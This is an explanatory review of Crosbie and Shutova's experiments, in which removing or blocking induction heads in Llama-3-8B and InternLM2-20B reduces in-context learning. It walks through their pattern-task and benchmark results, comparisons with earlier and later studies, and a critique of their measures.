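# Crosbie and Shutova on induction heads and in-context learning

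## Anthropic's induction-head hypothesis, 2021 to 2023

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova of the University of Amsterdam disabled a few percent of the attention heads in two large language models and found that the models lost much of their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The disabled components were "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it then more likely to come next. The experiment tested, in models of practical size, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic that this one simple mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from a prompt.

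A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In-context learning (ICL) is a model's use of information in its prompt to do better at a task, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French.

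### Attention heads and the induction mechanism

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Part of each layer, the MLP or feed-forward network, works on one token's vector at a time. The other part consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

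Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart very small transformers at Anthropic, with at most two layers and no MLPs. They showed that a head's work splits into two parts, which one can study separately. Leaving out a scaling constant, with $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

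The first expression is the query-key part, which determines which positions the head attends to. It scores the current position $i$ against each position $j$ up to $i$, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The second is the output-value part, which determines what the head outputs. It multiplies the vector at each position by $W_{OV}$ and sums the results, weighted by attention.

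An induction head uses these two parts to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Crosbie and Shutova give the example of a text that contains "vintage cars" and later repeats "vintage". In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the current position's vector. The vector at "cars" therefore includes the information that the preceding token was "vintage". When the model reaches the second "vintage", the query-key part of the induction head, in a later layer, matches the current token to this information and directs attention to "cars" (prefix matching). The output-value part then raises the score of "cars" as the next token (copying). If there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

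The rule is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it holds whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help. The heads still attended to the right positions.

This mechanism takes two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it connects. In the first layer, the vector at "cars" contains no information about "vintage", so a head there cannot distinguish a "cars" that followed "vintage" from one that followed "fast". The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined used a cruder method, repeating earlier tokens wherever they were plausible after the current one. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform the task. *What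 One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers suffice even when the head must match a run of several preceding tokens instead of one.

### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which extended the work on two-layer toy models to much larger transformers. They proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in transformers of any size, but called their evidence for this "preliminary and indirect". It came from 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (weights).

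They first needed to recognise induction heads in models too complicated to reverse-engineer, so they chose a behavioural test. They fed each model 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and calculated a prefix-matching score, the average attention each head gave to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored well and also raised the probability of the token it attended to. *some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong post by a researcher with six months' experience at Redwood Research, points out that a high score on random tokens leaves open both how a head in a large model produces the behaviour and what else it does on ordinary text. Random text has no regularities other than the repetition, so a head that does something more complex on ordinary text may fall back on induction.

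Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during the same period of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Nats measure prediction error, and a difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. One-layer models did not form induction heads and showed little of this improvement.

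The models' predictions changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position (the vector against which the head matches) with the key one position back:

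$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. With this change a single layer can perform induction, because the key at "cars" already contains some information from "vintage". One-layer models now showed the jump, which they had lacked before, and two-layer models showed it earlier. These results are good evidence that induction is the minimum a transformer needs for the jump, but they don't establish whether a large model, which has room for many other mechanisms, relies mainly on induction.

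The strongest evidence from Olsson and colleagues came from ablation, which means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest form, zero ablation, replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation, which Crosbie and Shutova would use, replaces it with an average output, so that later layers receive something closer to their normal input. Olsson and colleagues zero-ablated one head at a time and held the attention patterns of all the heads fixed. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing them also did harm in small models with MLPs, but the size of that harm is harder to interpret, because MLPs combine the outputs of several heads and can break for incidental reasons when one is removed.

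Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to six layers. A full set of ablations requires rerunning the model on 10,000 texts for every head at every saved stage of training, and the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. For the larger models, they had only the coincidence in timing, observed through 14 or 15 snapshots per model, and the general resemblance between large and small models. They themselves raised the most serious rival explanation, that the jump may mark the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that ability, and the others could matter more in a large enough model.

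### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either the token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new case correctly after being shown a few solved examples of the task. A ten-shot prompt contains ten examples and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose the token-loss measure because it covers every kind of text and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

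Olsson and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that the token-loss difference tracks few-shot ability. After the jump, the difference was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, whereas few-shot ability is well known to improve with size. They reply that a fixed gain is harder to achieve for a model that already predicts well by the 50th token. This is fair, but it also means that the number does not track ability in any simple way. Removing most of the non-induction heads in the small attention-only models also increased the difference, apparently because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for in-context learning to contribute.

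The two measures might also differ because of the text they use. Ordinary prose often repeats names and phrases, so copying what came next last time works well. In a few-shot prompt, the answer to the new case often appears nowhere in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later found that the two measures depend largely on different heads, and much of the subsequent dispute is about this difference.

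### Fuzzy matching

Literal copying cannot translate a sentence or classify a new example, so the hypothesis needed a broader kind of induction. Olsson and colleagues supposed that the heads in large models also match similar tokens, following the pattern [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in the model's internal representation. This is plausible because a head that compares vectors will respond to near matches as well as exact ones, and by the middle layers of a large model those vectors may encode meaning more than spelling.

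The evidence consisted of a few heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. One passed the random-token test and also tracked translations. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word to be predicted, adjusting for differences in word order. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

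Olsson and colleagues presented these suggestive cases as anecdotes. They had inspected where the heads attended and which outputs the heads directly made more likely, but had not removed the heads to see whether the model could still translate or classify. That test matters because a head can attend to the right place while another component supplies the answer.

The simple rule did not fully describe induction heads, even in the small models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version that attended only to exact matches and the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

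### Induction heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied the question in a much larger model and on actual tasks. They used Meta's open model OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads, and 14 standard language tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning. Testing every head by removing it would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from the gradient, which indicates how sensitive the model's error on the correct answer is to that head's output. They then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important.

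Removing attention heads hardly changed average accuracy until about 70% of them were gone, whether the prompts contained zero, one or five examples. A minority of the heads is therefore enough for the model to perform about as well on these tasks.

Some of the surviving heads were induction heads. Only a small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, had high prefix-matching scores, and they tended to rank as important. Removing the least important 20% of heads preserved most of the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only beyond 40%. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for Anthropic's view, while noting that other heads seemed capable of the same sophisticated behaviour. The curves also allow a less favourable reading. Between 40% and 70% removal, the model lost a good deal of its prefix-matching capacity but very little accuracy, so it evidently didn't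 need all of that capacity, although the removal orders behind the two curves differ slightly.

A head can be important because it helps the model learn from the examples, or because the model needs it to do the task at all. The importance rankings barely separate the two. The average rank correlation was 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot prompts, 0.39 between zero-shot and one-shot, and 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot. An overlap between induction heads and important heads is therefore weak evidence about in-context learning in particular.

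By the end of 2023, researchers had removed induction heads from small models and measured token-loss difference. They had also measured few-shot accuracy in a large model, but without removing its induction heads as a group. Two papers from that year came close to doing so. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found that ablating late-layer heads that copy wrong answers from misleading examples reduced the harm those examples did. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot prompts include some induction heads and others that fail the random-token test. But nobody had removed the heads that score highest on the induction test from a large model and measured the effect on its few-shot accuracy on specific tasks. Crosbie and Shutova posted the results of that experiment in July 2024 and published them in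 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

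## Removing induction heads in pattern tasks, 2024

Crosbie and Shutova tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Llama has 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32), and InternLM has 2,304 (48 layers of 48). They chose InternLM because it scored well on a test of finding one fact in a long text, a task that resembles what an induction head does. They began with artificial pattern tasks, where a model's training should help little, so it has to rely on the examples in the prompt.

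### Choosing and disabling the heads

Crosbie and Shutova first computed a prefix-matching score for every head, as Olsson and colleagues had done. They drew 50 random tokens, excluding the most common and least common 4% of the vocabulary, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged each head's score over five such sequences. In Llama, only about 3% of heads reached 0.3, though some scored as high as 0.98, meaning nearly all their attention went where an induction head's should.

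Crosbie and Shutova then disabled the top 1% of heads and, in separate runs, the top 3%. That works out to about 10 and 31 heads in Llama, and 23 and 69 in InternLM. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. They computed the averages over 500 texts of 3,000 tokens each, made by joining sentences from MNLI, a dataset that covers ten genres of spoken and written English. A disabled head therefore still contributes its typical output for English prose, but nothing that depends on the prompt.

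Disabling any 31 heads might do some harm, so Crosbie and Shutova also disabled the same number of random heads as a control. They matched these heads to the induction heads by layer, so if three induction heads were in layer 24, they drew three random heads from that layer too. Without this matching, a large effect could just mean that induction heads are in important layers. They ran the control nine times, combining three random draws of heads with three random choices of examples.

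### Is prefix matching enough?

An induction head both matches and copies, but the score measures only the matching. Crosbie and Shutova defend this by citing Bansal and colleagues' work on OPT-66B, where heads of little importance also tended to score well on copying. They concede that their score is a proxy and that only analyzing a head's internal workings could establish that it is a true induction head. They also leave open how the circuit forms in models like these, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values.

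Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, made the same choice for a similar reason. In the OPT-66B experiment, total copying capacity fell almost steadily from the first heads removed, so nearly every head seems to copy a little. This is a good argument against selecting heads by copying alone, but a weaker one against requiring both copying and attention to the right token, which would exclude any head that does something else with that token.

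Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced attention heads back to the training data that produced them. For previous-token heads they measured only attention. For induction heads they measured how much the head directly raised the score of the token it should copy, because an induction head has to move content as well as find it. By that standard, a matching score covers only the finding half of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues still accept Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion, and their point about the score does not show that the heads selected in Llama fail to copy.

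Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much better GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Mean-ablating the five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads removed 60.8% of this gain. Wang also used the model's weights alone to group heads by how closely the outputs of some align with the inputs of others. Ablating the 30-head group that contained all five induction heads removed 94.7% of the gain, while ablating random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, typically removed 1.9%. The other 25 heads in the group have very little effect individually, so tests of single heads miss them. Some may only supply the induction heads with their inputs.

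Five heads are about 3.5% of GPT-2 small, close to the 3% that Crosbie and Shutova removed in the larger of their two ablations. If Llama and InternLM are similar, removing 3% of heads leaves much of the induction ability in place, and the experiment understates how much the models depend on it. The experiment could also overstate this dependence, because a head with a high score may have other functions, such as carrying a representation of the task, which ablation also removes.

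### Letter patterns and word pairs

Three of the tasks use sequences of letters, and the model has to label patterned sequences "Foo" and random ones "Bar". These labels are arbitrary, so their meaning gives no hint of the task. In the repetition task, K T K T has the pattern and K T M B is random. In the recursion task, the pattern is one letter followed by another three times (K T T T). In the centre-embedding task, it is five letters that read the same in both directions (K T M T K). Each task has 500 sequences, half patterned and half random.

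The other tasks use pairs of words from categories that rarely occur together. In the first set, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The second set uses vegetables with vehicles, and body parts with musical instruments. After a short instruction to classify the sequences, a five-shot prompt for the first set has this form:

```
mango lion:Foo
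desk lawyer:Bar
cherry rabbit:Foo
couch artist:Bar
fig horse:Foo
cabinet scientist:
```

The correct answer is "Bar". The test software takes the most probable permitted label as the model's answer, so guessing gives 50%. Both models scored about 50% without examples.

For these two-label tasks, Crosbie and Shutova did not let the examples reuse words from the query. If the query is "mango shark", "mango monkey" cannot be an example. A head that matched only identical words would find no earlier "mango". It could still match the earlier colons, which each come just before a label, but half of those labels are wrong. To choose correctly, the model must favour labels that followed similar pairs, which is the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. The test doesn't show that induction heads do all of this matching, because earlier layers may already have added the pair's category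 to the vector at the colon, making the head's match easy.

The two-label version also has a shortcut, since either word alone gives the answer. For example, every pair that starts with a fruit is labelled "Foo". A harder version removes this shortcut by adding the crossed combinations, such as a fruit with a profession, and two more labels, "Mur" and "Res", so the model needs both words. Crosbie and Shutova gave the model 20 examples for this version, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

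### What happened to accuracy

Llama labelled 91.3% of sequences correctly on the repetition task with ten examples. Accuracy fell to 59.7% when the top 1% of induction heads were removed, about ten heads out of 1,024, and to 85.9% when the same number of random heads were removed. Removing the induction heads therefore eliminated roughly three quarters of the model's margin over guessing, compared with about an eighth for random heads. At 3%, accuracy was 51.5% without the induction heads, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 79.7% without random heads.

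The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt for two labels and 20 for four.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
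| Llama, fruit and furniture pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, fruit and furniture pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM, fruit and furniture pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
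| InternLM, fruit and furniture pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest decrease as "~32%", bringing performance close to random. This figure is the fall of 31.6 percentage points on the repetition task at 1% removal, which is 35% of the original accuracy. At 3% removal, accuracy on the same task fell by 39.8 points. "Close to random" is a fair description of Llama's results on the letter tasks at 3%, but at 1% it fits only centre-embedding, since accuracy on recursion was still 67.9%.

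InternLM lost less. On the letter tasks, removing the top 1% of heads lowered its score by 15 to 18 points, and removing the top 3% lowered it only slightly more, leaving it well above chance. Either the heads that matter most for these tasks are among the first 23 removed, or the model has other ways of doing them. On the four-label task, by contrast, the loss grew from 9.4 points at 1% to 36 at 3%.

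On two-label word pairs, both models were almost perfect with ten examples, and removing the top 1% made little difference. Llama's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the fruit and furniture pairs, compared with 11 points when the prompt had only five examples. Accuracy can miss damage to a model that is almost perfect, because the model can lose much of its confidence in the right label before the wrong one becomes more likely. Removing the top 3% still lowered Llama's accuracy by 30 points on one set of pairs and 32.2 on the other. The paper's text gives 18.3 points as the maximum loss for these tasks, but its table lists that number under the attention knockout experiment described below.

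Doan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with larger letter datasets and zero ablation, and recorded accuracy separately for patterned and random sequences. On ten-shot repetition, removing the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 44.4 points on random sequences but only 2.5 on patterned ones. At 3%, accuracy fell by 76.7 points on patterned sequences and rose by 14.5 on random ones. The damaged model was leaning towards "Foo" in the first case and "Bar" in the second, so an overall score near 50% may reflect a preference for one label. If the top heads simply detected patterns, removing 1% should have hurt accuracy on patterned sequences as well. Instead, the model seems to lose the connection between sequences and labels and fall back on one label. Which label it prefers may not mean much, since Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite trend on random sequences.

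Doan and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced broken text after losing induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova's scoring would not reveal this because it covers only the permitted labels. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect general damage to the model, though the random control limits how much this can explain.

They also objected to the word-pair tasks, because the "Bar" pairs follow a fixed rule and so are not really a patternless class. They replaced the "Bar" pairs with a mixture of unrelated pairs. Removing the top 3% of heads still lowered performance on the patterned pairs by 53 and 63 points in the two sets, so the effect does not depend on the "Bar" pairs having a fixed rule.

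### Zero ablation

Crosbie and Shutova first tried zero ablation and report the results in the appendix. When they ablated induction heads, the choice between zeros and averages made little difference on the letter tasks. With the top 1% of heads removed, Llama's ten-shot accuracy on repetition was 59.5% with zeros and 59.7% with averages. The choice mattered more for the two-label word pairs, where removing the top 3% left ten-shot accuracy about ten points higher with zeros.

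The random control changed more. Zeroing random heads moved Llama's ten-shot accuracy on the letter tasks by at most 1.2 points in either direction, even at 3%, whereas random removal in the main experiment lowered it by 5 to 12 points. But the appendix also changed how it chose random heads, drawing them from any layer except the last. A likely explanation is that the layers with many induction heads matter more for these tasks, whichever heads one removes from them. That can't fully explain the difference, because on the four-label tasks zeroing a random 1% of heads lowered accuracy by 6.4 and 10.2 points, more than the layer-matched control did.

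The effect is large in both comparisons but somewhat smaller in the layer-matched one, which is fairer. On ten-shot repetition with 1% of heads removed, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads is 26 points with layer matching and 31 without.

### Blocking the induction pattern

Ablation removes everything a head does, so it cannot show that induction is the part that matters. Crosbie and Shutova therefore looked at where the five highest-scoring heads in Llama attended on the fruit and furniture pairs. At the final colon, one head in layer 15 attended mainly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. At the end of the word "grape", the same head attended to tokens that had followed other fruits. Not every head did this at the final colon, and the pattern was clearest in later layers.

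They tested these observations with attention knockout, which stops a head from attending to chosen positions and leaves the rest of it intact. The method adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax. Leaving out the scaling constant again:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + M_{ij}\big), \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for each blocked pair}$$

Here $i$ is the current position and $j$ an earlier one. A score of minus infinity becomes an attention weight of zero, and the softmax redistributes the weight among the positions the head can still attend to. The paper prints the indices in the wrong order. To stop a later position $c$ from attending to an earlier position $r$, it sets $M_{rc} = -\infty$, but by its own convention the row is the position that attends, so the correct entry is $M_{cr}$. The printed entry would have no effect, because a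 transformer already prevents earlier positions from attending to later ones. The accuracies did change, so this is presumably a misprint and not an error in the experiment.

In the word-pair tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked each token from attending to the tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. A fruit could no longer attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to earlier labels. They treated labels and newlines as categories too. In the letter tasks, they applied the rule only to labels, newlines and colons.

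The next table compares this with full removal, for the top 3% of heads and the same numbers of examples as before.

| Task | Llama, heads removed | Llama, pattern blocked | InternLM, heads removed | InternLM, pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 51.5 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| Recursion | 52.9 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| Centre-embedding | 50.7 | 52.3 | 60.2 | 54.3 |
| Fruit and furniture pairs, two labels | 69.4 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 83.3 |
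| Fruit and furniture pairs, four labels | 40.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 | 37.4 |

In Llama, blocking the induction pattern usually did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, with the two-label word pairs as the main exception. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads work mainly through this pattern. In InternLM, blocking did more damage than removal, which they take as evidence that the heads depend on the pattern. A simpler explanation is that a blocked head still has to attend somewhere, and if it reads from the wrong positions it may pass misleading information to later layers, whereas a removed head contributes only a constant. If so, the extra damage is a side effect of the method and is weak evidence of how important induction is.

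The experiment also lacks the random-head control that the ablations had, since the tables include no runs that block the same positions in random heads. The labels are the only part of the prompt that shows what "Foo" and "Bar" stand for, so hiding them from any 31 heads might do harm. In InternLM, blocking did more damage than removal, so the much smaller damage from removing random heads entirely doesn't show that blocking them would do even less.

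In the letter tasks, the loss of accuracy is evidence that the models use induction heads to read the labels and follow the format of the list, but much weaker evidence that they use them to match letters. The knockout cut the links from colons to earlier labels, from labels to the newlines after earlier labels, and from newlines to the starts of earlier sequences. It left intact every link from one letter to another within a sequence. These include the textbook case of the mechanism, in which an induction head at the second K in K T K T should attend to the first T. In the word-pair tasks, the knockout cut links between the words themselves, but it also cut the links to labels and format, so the results can't separate the two effects.

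## Removing induction heads in ordinary language tasks, 2024

A model has to learn an artificial pattern from its examples, but it can often do an ordinary language task without them. To test whether induction heads also matter for ordinary tasks, Crosbie and Shutova removed the same heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and tested the models on seven standard benchmarks, using the same layer-matched random control.

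### The benchmarks

Each benchmark question has two possible answers. The first four benchmarks below come from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019).

- BoolQ: answering a yes-or-no question about a short passage
- RTE: deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a given text
- WIC: deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences
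- WSC: deciding whether a pronoun refers to a given noun
- ETHOS: detecting hate speech
- SST-2: judging whether a film review is positive or negative
- SUBJ: deciding whether a sentence expresses an opinion

Each prompt opens with an instruction, such as a question about whether the input contains hate speech, so a model can attempt the task with no examples. The answers are "Yes" and "No", except in SST-2, where Crosbie and Shutova used "Positive" and "Negative" because "Yes" and "No" led to poor zero-shot accuracy.

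Crosbie and Shutova's main measure is the ICL benefit, which is ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. They left out the tasks where examples gave the intact model no benefit: WSC for Llama, and BoolQ and SST-2 for InternLM. For instance, InternLM scored 88.6% on BoolQ without examples and 88.3% with ten.

### Measuring the lost benefit

Crosbie and Shutova report the damage as a percentage of the original benefit. With $A_{10}$ and $A_0$ for ten-shot and zero-shot accuracy, and a prime for the model with heads removed:

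$$B = A_{10} - A_0, \qquad B' = A'_{10} - A'_0, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{B - B'}{B}$$

On SUBJ, ten examples raise Llama's accuracy from 52.6% to 74.7%, a benefit of 22.1 points. With the top 1% of induction heads removed, the examples raise it from 52.7% to 60.7%, a benefit of 8.0 points. Removing these heads therefore reduces the benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads.

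The same calculation gives a much larger loss for SST-2, about 114%, because the original benefit is small. Llama scores 92.4% on SST-2 without examples and 94.6% with ten, a difference of only 2.2 points. Removing the heads lowers ten-shot accuracy by 2.1 points and raises zero-shot accuracy by 0.4, so the benefit becomes slightly negative and the loss exceeds 100%.

A percentage of such a small difference is very unstable. A one-point change in either of the damaged model's accuracies changes the loss by 45 percentage points in SST-2, but by only 4.5 in SUBJ. In the appendix, the SST-2 loss is 64% with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, although neither accuracy differs by more than 0.7 points between the two methods.

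The largest percentage decline reported in the paper is 350%, for BoolQ in Llama at 3% removal, where the original benefit was only 1.8 points. The accuracies describe the damage better. It was substantial, since ten-shot accuracy fell by 9.7 points, compared with 4.0 for random heads, on a test of 3,270 questions. Both the 350% and the 57.5% loss that the paper's text gives for SUBJ come from the zero-ablation results. The mean-ablation tables, which are supposed to be the main results, imply 422% and 63.8%.

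The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent, with the top 1% of induction heads or the same number of random heads removed.

| Task | Zero-shot, intact | Zero-shot, induction heads removed | Ten-shot, intact | Ten-shot, induction heads removed | Ten-shot, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.8 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| ETHOS | 70.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 67.2 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
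| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| SUBJ | 52.6 | 52.7 | 74.7 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| WIC | 51.4 | 51.3 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 59.3 |

Some of these differences come from a small number of answers. RTE has 278 validation questions, so Llama's 6.8-point drop is about 19 answers and InternLM's 3.6-point drop is about ten. The tables don't include margins of error.

### Does few-shot accuracy fall to the zero-shot level?

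Crosbie and Shutova write in their abstract that removing induction heads brings few-shot performance "close to that of zero-shot prompts". This fits Llama's results on RTE, where ten-shot accuracy falls to 72.6%, close to the intact model's 71.1% without examples. But the damaged model scores only 67.2% without examples, so examples still raise its accuracy by 5.4 points. Removing the top 3% of heads reduces that gain to 1.4 points.

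Llama's results on BoolQ and SST-2 also end up within half a point of the intact model's zero-shot score, but they started only about two points above it. On other tasks, the claim is too strong. Llama's ten-shot accuracy on SUBJ remains eight points above the zero-shot level. InternLM scores 73.5% on SUBJ with ten examples and the top 1% of heads removed, against 61.1% with no examples and all its heads. The figures support the weaker claim that, on tasks where examples originally helped by six points or more, removing the top 1% eliminated between a third and two thirds of the benefit, except for Llama on ETHOS.

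On ETHOS, Llama kept all of its benefit from in-context examples. Ten-shot accuracy was 79.8% without the induction heads, compared with a zero-shot score of 70.0%. Removing random heads did more harm, lowering ten-shot accuracy to 77.7%. With five examples the gap was wider, at 79.3% without induction heads and 76.7% without random ones. Crosbie and Shutova write that removing induction heads reduced the benefit more than removing random heads in every task. That is true of the zero-ablation results, but on ETHOS only because zero-shot accuracy rose by two points while ten-shot accuracy did not change.

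Removing 1% of heads at random also did slightly more harm to Llama's ten-shot accuracy on BoolQ. Zero-shot accuracy fell even more, by 5.9 points, so the benefit of examples nearly tripled by the paper's measure. A model can thus appear to learn more from its examples simply because it has become worse at the task without them.

### Arbitrary labels

With ordinary labels, a model may score well on ten-shot tests without relying much on the examples, because if it can recognise a favourable review, it can call it "Positive" without a demonstration. Crosbie and Shutova therefore repeated the tests with "Foo" and "Bar" as the answers, a method they took from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023). The model can still distinguish the two kinds of review, but only the examples show which word stands for which kind, and without that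 information it can only guess.

Arbitrary labels make the test harder, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments some tasks required a very large model. With these labels, Google's PaLM scored around chance on RTE at 8 and 62 billion parameters, and well above it only at 540 billion. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, also scored near chance on RTE (52.4%), WIC and BoolQ. Its accuracy had little room to fall, so Crosbie and Shutova did not run the ablations on Llama for these tasks. The newer InternLM, with 20 billion parameters, reached 80.1% on RTE and scored above chance on every task except WSC.

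The next table gives ten-shot accuracy with arbitrary labels, in per cent.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama, SUBJ | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama, ETHOS | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| InternLM, BoolQ | 80.7 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 63.6 | 78.8 |
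| InternLM, RTE | 80.1 | 61.7 | 77.7 | 59.8 | 81.6 |
| InternLM, ETHOS | 82.5 | 68.3 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| InternLM, SUBJ | 64.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 | 52.3 | 63.4 |
| InternLM, SST-2 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 94.1 |

SST-2 in Llama is the clearest case. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowers performance by 2.1 points with ordinary labels and 23.3 points with "Foo" and "Bar", while removing random heads lowers it by 1.0 point. Both versions use the same kind of reviews, and the intact model does almost equally well on each, but only the "Foo" and "Bar" version requires the model to learn the labels from the prompt.

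Llama's accuracy fell by 20.1 points on SUBJ and by 18.9 on ETHOS, which brought both close to chance. ETHOS is therefore no exception here, although random removal also lowered accuracy most on this task, by 8.0 points. The earlier ETHOS result may differ because examples with "Yes" and "No" help the model in some way that does not depend on these heads, such as by indicating how offensive a comment must be to count as hate speech.

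Removing 3% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy no more than removing 1%. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads responsible for in-context learning are among those with the highest prefix-matching scores. Only SST-2 supports this inference, because accuracy on the other two tasks was already near 50% and could hardly fall further.

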